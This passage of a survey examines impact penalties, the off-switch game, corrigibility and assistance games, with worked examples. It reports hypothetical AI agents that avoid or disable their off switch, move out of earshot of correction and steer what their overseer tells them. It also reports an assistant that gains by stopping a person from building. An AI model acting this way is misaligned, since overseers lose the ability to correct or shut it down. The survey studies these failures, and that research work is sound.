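| 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

At the highest weight the agent stops moving. Adding auxiliary goals also worsened the results. With eight of them, the agent earned a reward of only 0.2, whereas in the gridworlds extra goals had reduced side effects without any drawback. If AUP works by sampling the objectives that people might have, a larger sample should help. This result surprised Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, and they did not explain it. The SafeLife experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the penalty can work than that it works by preserving options.

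Later work has changed parts of the method and the test worlds. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright, 2020) trains a second agent only to avoid side effects in SafeLife, and penalises the main agent when its choices differ from the second agent's. The second agent can guide other tasks without retraining, and the results were about as good as with a penalty for each task. But the second agent learns from SafeLife's own measure of side effects, which AUP does not use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps AUP's baseline but penalises only losses, which is the version that failed Correction in 2019. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) swaps the box in the corner for a database migration that can irreversibly replace the old structure.

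### Objections to penalising impact

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) examines the baseline, the measure of change and the penalty weight. Doing nothing is a poor baseline for an agent driving on a motorway, because an unsteered car will probably crash. Simulating the future by assuming the agent acts once and then does nothing has a similar fault, because a robot that jumps could not plan its landing. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead.

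They also argue that in a chaotic world every action changes almost everything, so a large penalty will stop an agent from acting at all and a small one won't make it careful. SafeLife is some evidence against this, because AUP did well in the task with random spawners. However, AUP's auxiliary goal compressed the whole scene into one number, which probably hid most of the chaos. Lindner and colleagues doubt that such coarse descriptions will always be available, since more capable agents may need detailed ones to predict the effects of their actions.

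A penalty on the size of a change also ignores whether the change is good. In their example, a chemical plant's controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste, so it may choose a reaction that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. AUP can avoid this if the auxiliary goals reflect what people value, but then the designer has to specify those values, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. The exact solution also requires the designer to specify them, in the form of $D$. With random goals, AUP avoids harmful changes only to the extent that they also reduce the agent's abilities.

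Schimpf and Fluri, in an Alignment Forum post written for the AI Safety Camp, object that some drastic actions are necessary. They imagine an AI that could prevent a second, hostile AI from being built. AUP would penalise it for doing so. Krakovna's auxiliary reward for future tasks would instead drop to zero. Its reference agent does nothing, so in that agent's simulated world the hostile AI is built and makes every future task impossible. The real agent would then be left with only its flawed task reward, even if it had saved the real world. Schimpf and Fluri ran no experiments, but the zero reward follows directly from giving credit only for tasks that both agents can complete.

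Schimpf and Fluri also want guarantees that hold when a system first acts in the real world. AUP has to learn its Q-values beforehand, either in a simulation that may not match reality or in the real world without protection. *Conservative Agency* proves that the learned penalty converges to the correct one in a finite world. That is a stronger guarantee than Schimpf and Fluri find for the other methods, but it doesn't limit the damage done while learning. In reply to a comment, they agreed that an agent could start under tight restrictions that loosen as it learns, or ask people to approve drastic actions.

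The usual advice for choosing the weight $\lambda$ is to start high and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues point out that the range of good values may be narrow, so a designer who lowers the weight in steps could go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm. In SafeLife, the reward fell by 61% when the weight rose from 0.1 to 0.5. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight automatically, raising it after each failure and lowering it after each success, which keeps the long-run failure rate near a chosen target. This method suits mistakes that are tolerable at some rate, but it is less useful for preventing irreversible ones, such as breaking a vase.

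### Whether a trained agent would adopt the penalty

AUP was originally meant to do more than protect vases. In his early post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner hoped for a measure that would make even a highly intelligent agent with the wrong goals do small bad things instead of big ones. Hubinger (2019), in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, doubts that a penalty can do this. A system may end up pursuing a goal that differs from its training objective but led to the same behaviour in training. In that case, adding a penalty to the objective won't help much. If the system does pursue its training objective, the penalty has to capture nearly everything people value, in which case Hubinger sees little left for it to add.

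The second part of this argument seems too strong. A penalty that protects half of what the designer forgot is still useful if she can correct the rest later, as she can in the delayed specification game. The first part is harder to answer, and Turner and colleagues largely concede it. They write that having a formula for the motivation they want doesn't tell them how to train an AI to have it, and they call this the top technical challenge in AI alignment. Turner also doesn't claim in the dissertation that AUP reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

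AUP averages the changes that an action causes in the value of many goals. Hubinger suggests using the standard deviation of those changes instead, to test whether an AI system serves some goals much better than others, such as those that are easy to specify. A commenter replied that no system can achieve some goals, such as building perpetual motion machines, so even a fair system would appear biased unless the measure allowed for this.

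*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) returns to Filan's question of whose options these methods protect. It proposes first ruling out any action that would harm the person in the agent's care, then letting the agent pursue its objective using only the remaining actions. Lindner and colleagues still consider impact penalties promising, and suggest that a high penalty could prompt the agent to ask its designer for feedback. An agent that can ask may learn part of its objective early, which the delayed specification game does not allow.

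## If the agent can affect when or what it is told

In the delayed specification game, the agent can't influence when the human speaks, and what she says is always true. A real robot could ask its owner what she wants, move out of earshot, or talk her into wanting something easier. Whether it has a reason to do any of these things depends on what the announcement is worth to it.

### What being told is worth

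In the vase-and-flowers example, hearing the objective at once raises the expected value for a robot in Goal from 18 to 19.9, a gain of 1.9. In Broken the gain is zero, because the robot has no options to choose between. The gain is never negative, since the robot can always act as if it had heard nothing.

The robot in Goal would give up some reward to hear the objective. If its owner will state the objective only when asked, and asking takes one step, during which the robot earns no reward, then asking is worth $0.95 \times 19.9 = 18.9$, compared with 18 for staying silent. If asking takes two such steps, it is worth 17.96, so the robot stays silent.

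Turner and colleagues assume that the time of the announcement is independent of everything the agent does. Their trade-off survives without this assumption, provided the time still doesn't depend on the objective. Let $p(s)$ be the chance that the human speaks when the agent is in state $s$, and let $W(s)$ be the most the agent can expect just before it finds out whether she speaks. Then

$$W(s) = p(s)\,V^*_D(s) + \big(1-p(s)\big)\Big[\bar{R}(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,W(s')\Big].$$

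This is the equation for a changing chance of an announcement, but the chance now depends on the state instead of the step. $V^*_D(s)$ is never smaller than the bracketed term, so raising $p(s)$ never lowers the agent's best score, and the agent has a reason to go where people can correct it.

The agent's questions may also be a nuisance. If a robot gains 0.9 by asking about flowers, it will wake its owner at night to ask, unless the objectives in $D$ include letting her sleep.

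All this assumes an agent that maximises expected reward. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, objects that AI agents might not value learning. Some decision rules lead an agent to refuse free information. Suppose an agent judges each plan by its worst outcome but ignores outcomes with a probability below 5%. An action will bring either 10 or, with probability 4%, a disaster. The agent ignores the disaster and values the action at 10. Now suppose it can first look at a warning light that comes on 20% of the time. When the light is on, the chance of disaster is 20%, which is too high to ignore, so an agent that looked would switch to a safe action worth 1. Looking therefore has a 20% chance of leaving the agent with 1, so it values looking at 1 and prefers not to look.

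### Moving out of reach

A robot that values the announcement may still go where it can't hear it if the reward there is high enough. Suppose Goal leads to a basement whose door locks behind the robot, and its owner can't reach it there. If she only wants the robot on the far side, it earns more per step in the basement than the 1 it would earn in Goal. If she wants flowers, it earns nothing in the basement. With a 10% chance of an announcement at each step, the robot waits in Goal unless the basement gives at least 21% more reward than Goal. With a 1% chance, 2.1% more is enough. A robot in Broken would go out of reach for any gain.

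These are correct decisions if the robot knows where its owner can reach it. A robot that uses Turner and colleagues' constant-chance solution assumes the same $p$ everywhere. If a back room out of earshot had a slightly higher proxy reward and the same options, the robot would wait there, expecting an announcement that could never reach it. Its prospects would be worth about 18 there and 19.3 in Goal. The designer can fix this by giving the robot the right $p(s)$, so the theorem still holds, although distance changes its terms.

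### The off-switch game

People also want to be able to stop a robot without giving it a new objective. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would allow this. The robot is considering an action that is worth $U$ to the human. She knows $U$, but the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

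Suppose $U$ is 4 with probability 0.75 and −8 with probability 0.25. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when it is worth 4 and stops it when it is worth −8, so waiting is worth $0.75 \times 4 = 3$. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between waiting and its best alternative,

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi^{\mathrm{H}}(U)\,U\big] - \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\big),$$

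where $\pi^{\mathrm{H}}(U)$ is the probability that she lets it act. Here $\Delta = 2$. If she is rational, the first term is $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, and $\Delta$ is Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value with the robot in place of the dam. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The result depends on the human's choice carrying information about $U$. If the robot were switched off at random, waiting would be worth some fraction of $\mathbb{E}[U]$, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. A robot that believes the human's choice is unrelated to $U$ therefore has no reason to leave the switch alone.

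### A human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

In the example with 4 and −8, suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$. Waiting is then worth $3 - 5e$ and acting at once is worth 1, so the robot should wait if $e$ is below 40%. If the robot thinks the action is bad with probability only 5%, waiting is worth $3.8 - 4.2e$ and acting at once is worth 3.4, so it should wait only if $e$ is below about 9.5%. If the robot is certain the action is good, any chance of human error makes waiting worse than acting.

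Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general condition for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. It should wait if

$$\sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d\pi^{\mathrm{H}}}{dU}\right] > |\mu|\, \Pr(C),$$

where $C$ is the event that she overrules its best guess. The derivative measures how much more likely she is to allow an action as the action gets better. The right side is what the robot would lose if she overruled it equally often but at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

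A designer could make a robot more deferential by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but the robot would then do less good. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

Mistakes matter in the delayed specification game too. Suppose the robot is in Goal and gives the flowers a probability of $q$, below one half, and its owner announces the wrong one of the two objectives with probability $e$. Going to the flowers when she announces them gains 19 if she is right and loses 19 if she is wrong. A robot that always obeys therefore gains, on average,

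$$19\big[q(1-e) - (1-q)e\big] = 19\,(q-e)$$

from hearing her. With $q = 0.1$, this is 1.9 if she never errs and 0.95 if she errs 5% of the time. If she errs more than 10% of the time, obeying is worse than never hearing her, and a robot that is free to choose will ignore a request for flowers.

The lemma that the agent should pursue whatever the human announces no longer holds. The trade-off still holds if the designer replaces the future-task value with the value of an imperfect message. But the formula also shows that a confident agent can ignore what it is told. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that the human wants flowers, it will ignore a request for them from anyone who errs more than 1% of the time.

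*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a debate about whether it is desirable for a robot to ignore a human who is making a mistake. It is desirable if the robot's confidence is justified, as it is in the car with the toddler, but the off switch is mainly for cases where the robot's confidence is unjustified.

### A human who knows less than the agent

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an agent can have good reason not to wait for the human, even if the human is perfectly rational.

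In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The code for the job is written for one of these versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. If the code never runs, the payoff is 0.

| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

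If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. Her best policy is then to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which gives an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, she can infer from the question that the code is newer, and the average rises to 1.75.

Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between these extremes, the assistant can defer less as the human learns more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when she can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the best policy is to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Letting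 the assistant send a short message before it acts can also make it defer less.

This does not undermine Turner and colleagues' theorem, because the human in their model announces a whole reward function instead of saying yes or no. Garber and colleagues show that if the human can tell the assistant everything she has observed, the assistant never needs to ask for permission. But a designer who replaces the announcement with an off switch loses this protection.

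### A prior that excludes the truth

An agent has a reason to accept correction only if it thinks it might be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error removes that possibility. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the assistance game with paperclips and staples.) A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, or 2.5 per game on average, which is more than she can gain from all the other games.

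Carey then adds an off switch that the human can use before the damage is done. The faulty robot ignores it because it calculates that shutting down is worth 0 and carrying on is worth at least 2. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the human can order the safe action and switch off any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But this fails if the robot can avoid the place where the switch works, because the faulty robot will take another route so that it doesn't have to obey.

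Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't help much. If the reward is large, even a robot without the error switches itself off instead of working. Carey also tries giving it exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on, an approach called utility indifference. The robot then accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch would lower its reward at all, but avoids the switch if that would raise its reward even slightly, for example by letting it use the switch's parts for something else.

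The same thing happens in the vase example. Suppose the prior gives the flowers zero probability ($q = 0$), and the designer hard-codes the robot to pursue whatever its owner announces. The robot then values hearing her at $-19e$. If it thinks she errs 1% of the time, it would give up as much as 0.19 to stay out of earshot. Hard-coded obedience seemed to solve the problem of an objective with zero probability, but it gives the robot a reason to avoid hearing the order.

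This failure does break the theorem. The formula still gives the best policy under the wrong prior, but that policy can include resisting the correction that would reveal the error. Carey points out that the guarantees for the off-switch game also require correct beliefs, and that designers who could be sure of those would have little need for a switch. Carey calls for a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is full of errors and that the system has no incentive to remove. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an agent in an assistance game shuts down when it should, including that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows everything she observes.

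### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that uncertainty about the objective will not keep an advanced AI correctable, even if nobody makes a programming error. The uncertain AI defers because people know something it doesn't. But it could instead refuse to be switched off, learn what they know, and then act on it. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason left to defer. It can foresee this, so it may resist being switched off now.

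This objection already applies, in a simple form, to the off-switch game. In the example with 4 and −8, asking a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 2.5. A robot that could disable its switch and discover $U$ for itself would get 3, minus any utility it lost by investigating. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, since the human's decision is the only source of information about the objective in their game.

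A robot that stops listening to its owner once it has concluded what she wants is a danger to her only if that conclusion is wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that believes people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour. It is unsure only about the colour, so once it asks and learns that the answer is red, it has no further use for people.

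Stuart Russell, a co-inventor of the off-switch game, replied that this AI has an absurd prior, which gives zero probability to every objective except paperclips. He said an AI with a broad prior would keep some uncertainty, act cautiously and ask for permission. He also argued that even an AI whose final objective was 0.1% off would probably serve people far better than they could serve themselves. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects useful evidence, not when it becomes certain. He also thinks that any rule people can now write down for learning human values would end up far from those values.

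Astral Codex Ten concludes that they disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. The objection is therefore largely another version of Carey's. Uncertainty gives the AI a reason to listen while it thinks people can still teach it something, but it doesn't protect against errors in the prior or in how the AI interprets evidence. Neth's other, similar objection is that even an agent that values learning might not be certain that it will learn our actual preferences.

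A sufficiently broad prior is also hard to build. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described assistance games as mainly a tool for analysis. Hadfield-Menell thought that simply designing a current system as the solution to one would not meaningfully reduce existential risk, because current inference methods can't track the kinds of uncertainty a truly advanced system would need.

The objection applies once the agent has evidence about the objective other than the announcement. The delayed specification game rules out such evidence.

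### Steering what the human says

So far, the agent has aimed to satisfy an objective that exists whether or not anyone announces it. Many systems instead adopt whatever objective a person gives them. If such an agent judges its plans by the objective it will end up with, and can influence what the person says, it has a reason to make the person ask for something easy. The table shows the value of its prospects in the vase example.

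| State | Never told | Told the truth | Chooses what it is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 18 | 19.9 | 20 |
| Detour | 17.1 | 19 | 19 |
| Broken | 18 | 18 | 20 |

The agent in Broken gains nothing from hearing the truth, but it has the most to gain from influencing what it is told. It earns nothing if its owner wants flowers, so it does better if she says that she only ever wanted it on the far side. An agent that plans from the start to influence what she says breaks the vase whatever the chance of an announcement, because the short route is worth $0.95 \times 20 = 19$ to it and the detour is worth $0.95^2 \times 20 = 18.05$.

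The theorem fails here because the agent no longer averages over the objectives in $D$. It values each state by the easiest objective it can get itself assigned from there, so staying able to achieve many different objectives is worth much less.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties that a learning process should have. It is unriggable if the agent's policy can't change which reward function it will learn on average. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on what the world is like, so that the agent's actions merely reveal it. For an uninfluenceable process, the probability of a reward function $R$ after a history $h$ is

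$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h),$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the possible worlds. The history affects only what the agent believes about the world.

In one example, a child can ask only one parent for career advice and will adopt whichever career that parent recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier.

| What the parents would say | Type of process | What asking does |
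|---|---|---|
| The same career, either one equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Reveals a fact |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Decides the career if the parents would disagree |
| The mother says banker, the father doctor | Riggable | Lets the child choose |

In the last case, the child asks the mother. The middle case can be harmful, even though the chance of each career is a half whichever parent the child asks. Armstrong and colleagues show this with a chess example. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its reward is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. It still has an even chance of each reward function, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap it earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

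With a riggable process, the agent may even follow a policy that is certain to earn less under every reward function it might learn, because that policy raises the chance of learning an easier one.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process is equivalent on average to an uninfluenceable one if the set of possible worlds is large enough. They also propose making any process uninfluenceable by using the objective the human would have given if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. The agent then gains nothing by persuading her. But it has to work out what she would have said, and the designer has to choose the default policy, which is as awkward as choosing a baseline.

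The delayed specification game is uninfluenceable by construction, because the true objective is fixed before the agent acts. An agent that seeks that objective has no reason to make its owner announce a different one. If it did so in Goal, it would lose the 1.9 that an honest announcement is worth.

### Accepting correction without being uncertain

An agent that accepts correction and shutdown is called corrigible. One way to try to build such an agent is to make it uncertain about its objective. *AGI Safety Literature Review* lists two others: making the agent indifferent to shutdown, and making it act as if shutdown will never happen.

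*The shutdown problem* (2024), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, describes the problem of designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise do their work well. Its theorems suggest that agents satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often fail. Such an agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers the button unpressed, or cause it if it prefers the button pressed, and an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The robot that wakes its owner to ask about flowers fails similarly, because it tries to cause its own correction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because it may be good for an agent to encourage a shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

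In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that a robot needs to be uncertain about what a person wants, but that this isn't enough. They prove that a robot stays under the supervision of a person who makes mistakes only if it represents this uncertainty. However, people who train AI systems usually have to say which of two answers is better, even when they find the two incomparable, so they may choose one answer today and the other tomorrow. This makes them look irrational to the robot, which then has less reason to defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want robots to learn incomplete preferences, which allow for the answer "I can't compare these".

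For shutdown, they propose that obeying the instruction should take absolute priority over every other task, so that no amount of useful work could make up for evading it. But a strict priority is awkward when outcomes are uncertain, because the robot would seemingly have to give up any amount of work to reduce its chance of missing an instruction by a billionth.

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from an ordinary goal and changes how the agent is rewarded for pursuing it:

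1. The agent gets a free option to refuse any update to its goal. It then has no reason to do anything costly to prevent updates, such as disabling a button.
2. For each action, it receives the total reward it predicts it would earn under the original goal if it refused updates. It receives this immediately, whether or not it refuses.
3. It receives a small bonus for accepting updates.

The agent chooses the same actions as before but accepts corrections. Hudson proves that accepting corrections doesn't reduce its performance before an update arrives, for any goal that doesn't include a preference about what the agent's goal is. The agent doesn't need to be uncertain about anything, and its goal doesn't need to resemble what people want.

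The agent also has no reason to prepare for the correction it will accept. If its goal is the proxy reward in the vase example, it compares the routes as though its owner will never change its objective, so it breaks the vase. When she asks for flowers, it accepts the new objective but can't achieve it. A designer could instead apply the transformation to the reward function $R'$ from Turner and colleagues' constant-chance solution, which already includes the value of keeping the flowers possible.

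*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) likewise treats obedience as only part of what makes an agent safe to correct. Carey proves that an AI system won't harm its human overseer if it obeys shutdown instructions, makes sure shutting down does no harm, and has an overseer vigilant enough to give the instruction when needed.

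## Learning the objective gradually, and what trained agents do

In the delayed specification game, the agent learns nothing about its objective until the human announces it. Most people reveal what they want earlier. If the owner in the vase-and-flowers example goes into the garden with scissors, she probably wants flowers, and a robot that sees her should take that into account.

### Reward, options and information

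To take hints, the agent needs a model of how the human behaves under each possible objective. Let $\pi^{\mathrm{H}}(a \mid s, R)$ be the probability that she takes action $a$ in state $s$ when the true objective is $R$. After seeing her take that action, the agent changes its belief from $b$ to

$$b'(R) = \frac{b(R)\,\pi^{\mathrm{H}}(a \mid s, R)}{\sum_{R'} b(R')\,\pi^{\mathrm{H}}(a \mid s, R')}.$$

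Suppose the robot is in Goal (the far side, with the vase intact). No announcement will ever come, but the robot gets one look into the garden. The owner is there with probability 0.8 if she wants flowers and 0.05 if she doesn't. The robot initially assigns a 10% probability to her wanting flowers. If it sees her, this rises to $0.08/(0.08+0.045) = 64\%$, and the robot should go to Flowers, since the move is worthwhile above 50%. If she isn't there, her absence is evidence that she doesn't want flowers, unlike silence in the delayed specification game, so the probability falls to about 2% and the robot stays where it is.

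The look raises the robot's prospects from 18 to about 18.67, while a full announcement would raise them to 19.9. In general, the most an agent can expect in state $s$ with belief $b$ is

$$W(s,b) = \bar{R}_b(s) + \gamma \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[W(s',b')\big],$$

where $\bar{R}_b$ is the average reward function under $b$. An action can now pay off through the reward in the next state $s'$, through the options that $s'$ leaves open, and through what the agent learns on the way, which changes $b'$.

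The value of keeping options open and the value of information depend on each other. In Broken, the look is worth nothing, because the robot can't act on what it sees. A robot that expects only this one look has too little reason to protect the vase, because the detour is worth $0.95^2 \times 18.67 = 16.8$ and the short route 17.1. The robot in Goal would give up a step's reward to hear the announcement, but not for the look.

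If the human's behaviour changes only what the agent knows, $W(s,b)$ is at least what the agent could get by maximising the average reward, and at most the future-task value. So gradual learning gives the agent the same kind of reason to keep its options open as an announcement does, but usually a weaker one. It also makes planning much harder, because the agent has to plan over every belief it might come to hold, which in general is as hard as solving any other POMDP.

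### When a wrong guess costs nothing

Fern and Tadepalli found a class of problems in which an assistant can do well without planning ahead. The problem of the doorman who doesn't know where a person is going belongs to this class, because the person manages competently on her own and unsuitable help does her no harm. The assistant earns a reward of 1 for each offer she accepts, so its regret compared with an assistant that knows the goal is the number of offers she refuses.

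Their short-sighted assistant always offers the help most likely to be welcome, judging by the prior probabilities of the goals that the person's behaviour has not yet ruled out. Fern and Tadepalli prove that its expected regret is at most the entropy of the goal distribution,

$$H = \sum_g p(g)\, \log_2 \frac{1}{p(g)}.$$

Each wrong offer eliminates at least half of the remaining probability. Suppose the assistant offers action $h$, and the person refuses it and does $a$ instead. The only goals still possible are those that $a$ suits and $h$ doesn't. If the goals that $h$ suits held at least half of the probability, her refusal has eliminated that half. If they held less than half, then so did the goals that $a$ suits, because the assistant would otherwise have offered $a$, and all the remaining goals are among those.

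After $n$ wrong offers, at most $2^{-n}$ of the probability is left. The true goal $g$ is always part of what is left, so $p(g) \leq 2^{-n}$. Therefore $n$ is at most $\log_2 (1/p(g))$. Averaging this bound over the goals gives the entropy. For example, if four goals have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the assistant makes at most 1, 2, 3 and 3 wrong offers, or at most 1.75 on average.

No assistant can do much better in general. Fern and Tadepalli describe a problem with equally likely goals in which any assistant makes at least half as many wrong offers as the bound allows. They also show how a wrong prior affects the bound. If the assistant treats the four goals as equally likely, the bound rises only from 1.75 to 2. But if it gives zero probability to a goal the person might have, there is no bound.

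The result depends on mistakes doing no lasting harm. A doorman who opens the wrong door can open the right one next. If the vase robot acts on its owner's most likely wish in the same short-sighted way, it takes the short route and breaks the vase, and it can't undo this if it later learns that the owner wanted the vase intact.

### Search over a learned belief

*AssistanceZero* studies a game in which an assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The game takes place in a world based on the video game Minecraft, with $11 \times 10 \times 10$ cells that each hold one of ten types of block, including air. Both players gain 1 point for every block that either of them correctly places or removes, and both lose 1 point for every mistake that either of them makes. There are $10^{400}$ possible houses, as mentioned earlier.

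The researchers first tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. PPO easily learned to build a house when it was given the plan, but it learned to do almost nothing when the plan was hidden. The reward was noisy because it depended on the person's actions as well as the assistant's, and because even a sensible guess about the house was sometimes wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern in this noise was that touching blocks lost points.

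The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. A neural network takes in everything that has happened so far and predicts how likely each type of block is in each cell of the finished house. This requires about 11,000 probabilities, instead of one for each possible house. The network also predicts what the person will do next. A search algorithm, similar to the one the program AlphaZero uses for chess and Go, then simulates sequences of actions, using these predictions in place of the hidden plan of the house. The network learns to choose the actions that the search favours.

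The table shows the results with a simulated person, for houses that did not occur in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, search switched off after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

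The last row shows that the search helped during training, by giving the network better examples to learn from. The best PPO variant learned only from the reward for blocks it placed itself. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may gain by stopping the person from building so that it can build instead.

The accuracy of the assistant's belief about the goal depends on its model of human behaviour. Simulated people who maximised reward completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. A model that combined planning with imitation of five recorded people came much closer to real behaviour, and the researchers used it to train their final assistant. Participants rated that assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for one that had learned by imitating an expert helper and 4.0 for the expert. They were impressed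 that when they corrected the assistant by breaking one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

This is strong evidence that an agent can act usefully on a belief about an enormous number of goals. Either player can remove a misplaced block, so the game does not test whether the agent is cautious.

### Learning what a person's actions mean

A person can help the assistant by choosing actions that reveal her goal, but only if the assistant interprets them as she intends. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies how the two can learn to coordinate in this way over $T$ rounds. In each round, the person acts on her current preference and the assistant responds. The paper measures success by assistance regret, which is how far the two fall short of the best fixed pair of rules they could have chosen in hindsight.

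Finding the best pair is too hard, so the algorithms aim for a fraction $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of its reward. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP. The total shortfall from that target over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. If the two agree on a code in advance, the total grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constant factors, the average shortfall after 10,000 rounds is then 0.01 instead of 0.1. Each round starts afresh, so an early misunderstanding loses the pair only that round's reward and doesn't limit their later options.

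*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an example in which a robot has too little time to learn what a person wants. The two have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. She wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose she wants the wide shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 20%. She puts her block at the side. The robot assumes that she works as though she were alone, so it expects that someone who wanted the tall shape would also start at the side half of the time. Its probability for the wide shape therefore rises only to $0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 33\%$, and it puts its block on top, which completes the tall shape. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have put its own at the side, which also completes the tall shape. Whenever the robot starts with a probability below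 one third, nothing she does can get her the wide shape.

The proposed robot assumes instead that she chooses her action to inform it. A person who wanted the tall shape could have made that clear by building upwards, without losing anything, so a block at the side must mean the wide shape. The robot becomes certain after one action. This works whenever each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it. The calculation takes no longer than planning for a known goal.

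The certainty is also a risk, because a person who wants the tall shape but happens to start at the side, without thinking about signals, will get the wide one. Although this robot is easier to direct than one that takes her actions literally, she is also more likely to mislead it by accident.

### Language-model agents and unclear requests

Today's most widely used assistants are language models with tools for tasks such as deleting files or booking appointments. Developers don't give them an explicit prior over objectives, and the models don't calculate future-task value. Whatever caution they have comes from their training and instructions, so researchers have to measure it by experiment.

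Trained agents often don't ask when they should. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models workplace tasks with important details missing, along with a tool for asking the user. Each model ran 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions and Claude's came 50% of the way through, which may be too late if the task is irreversible.

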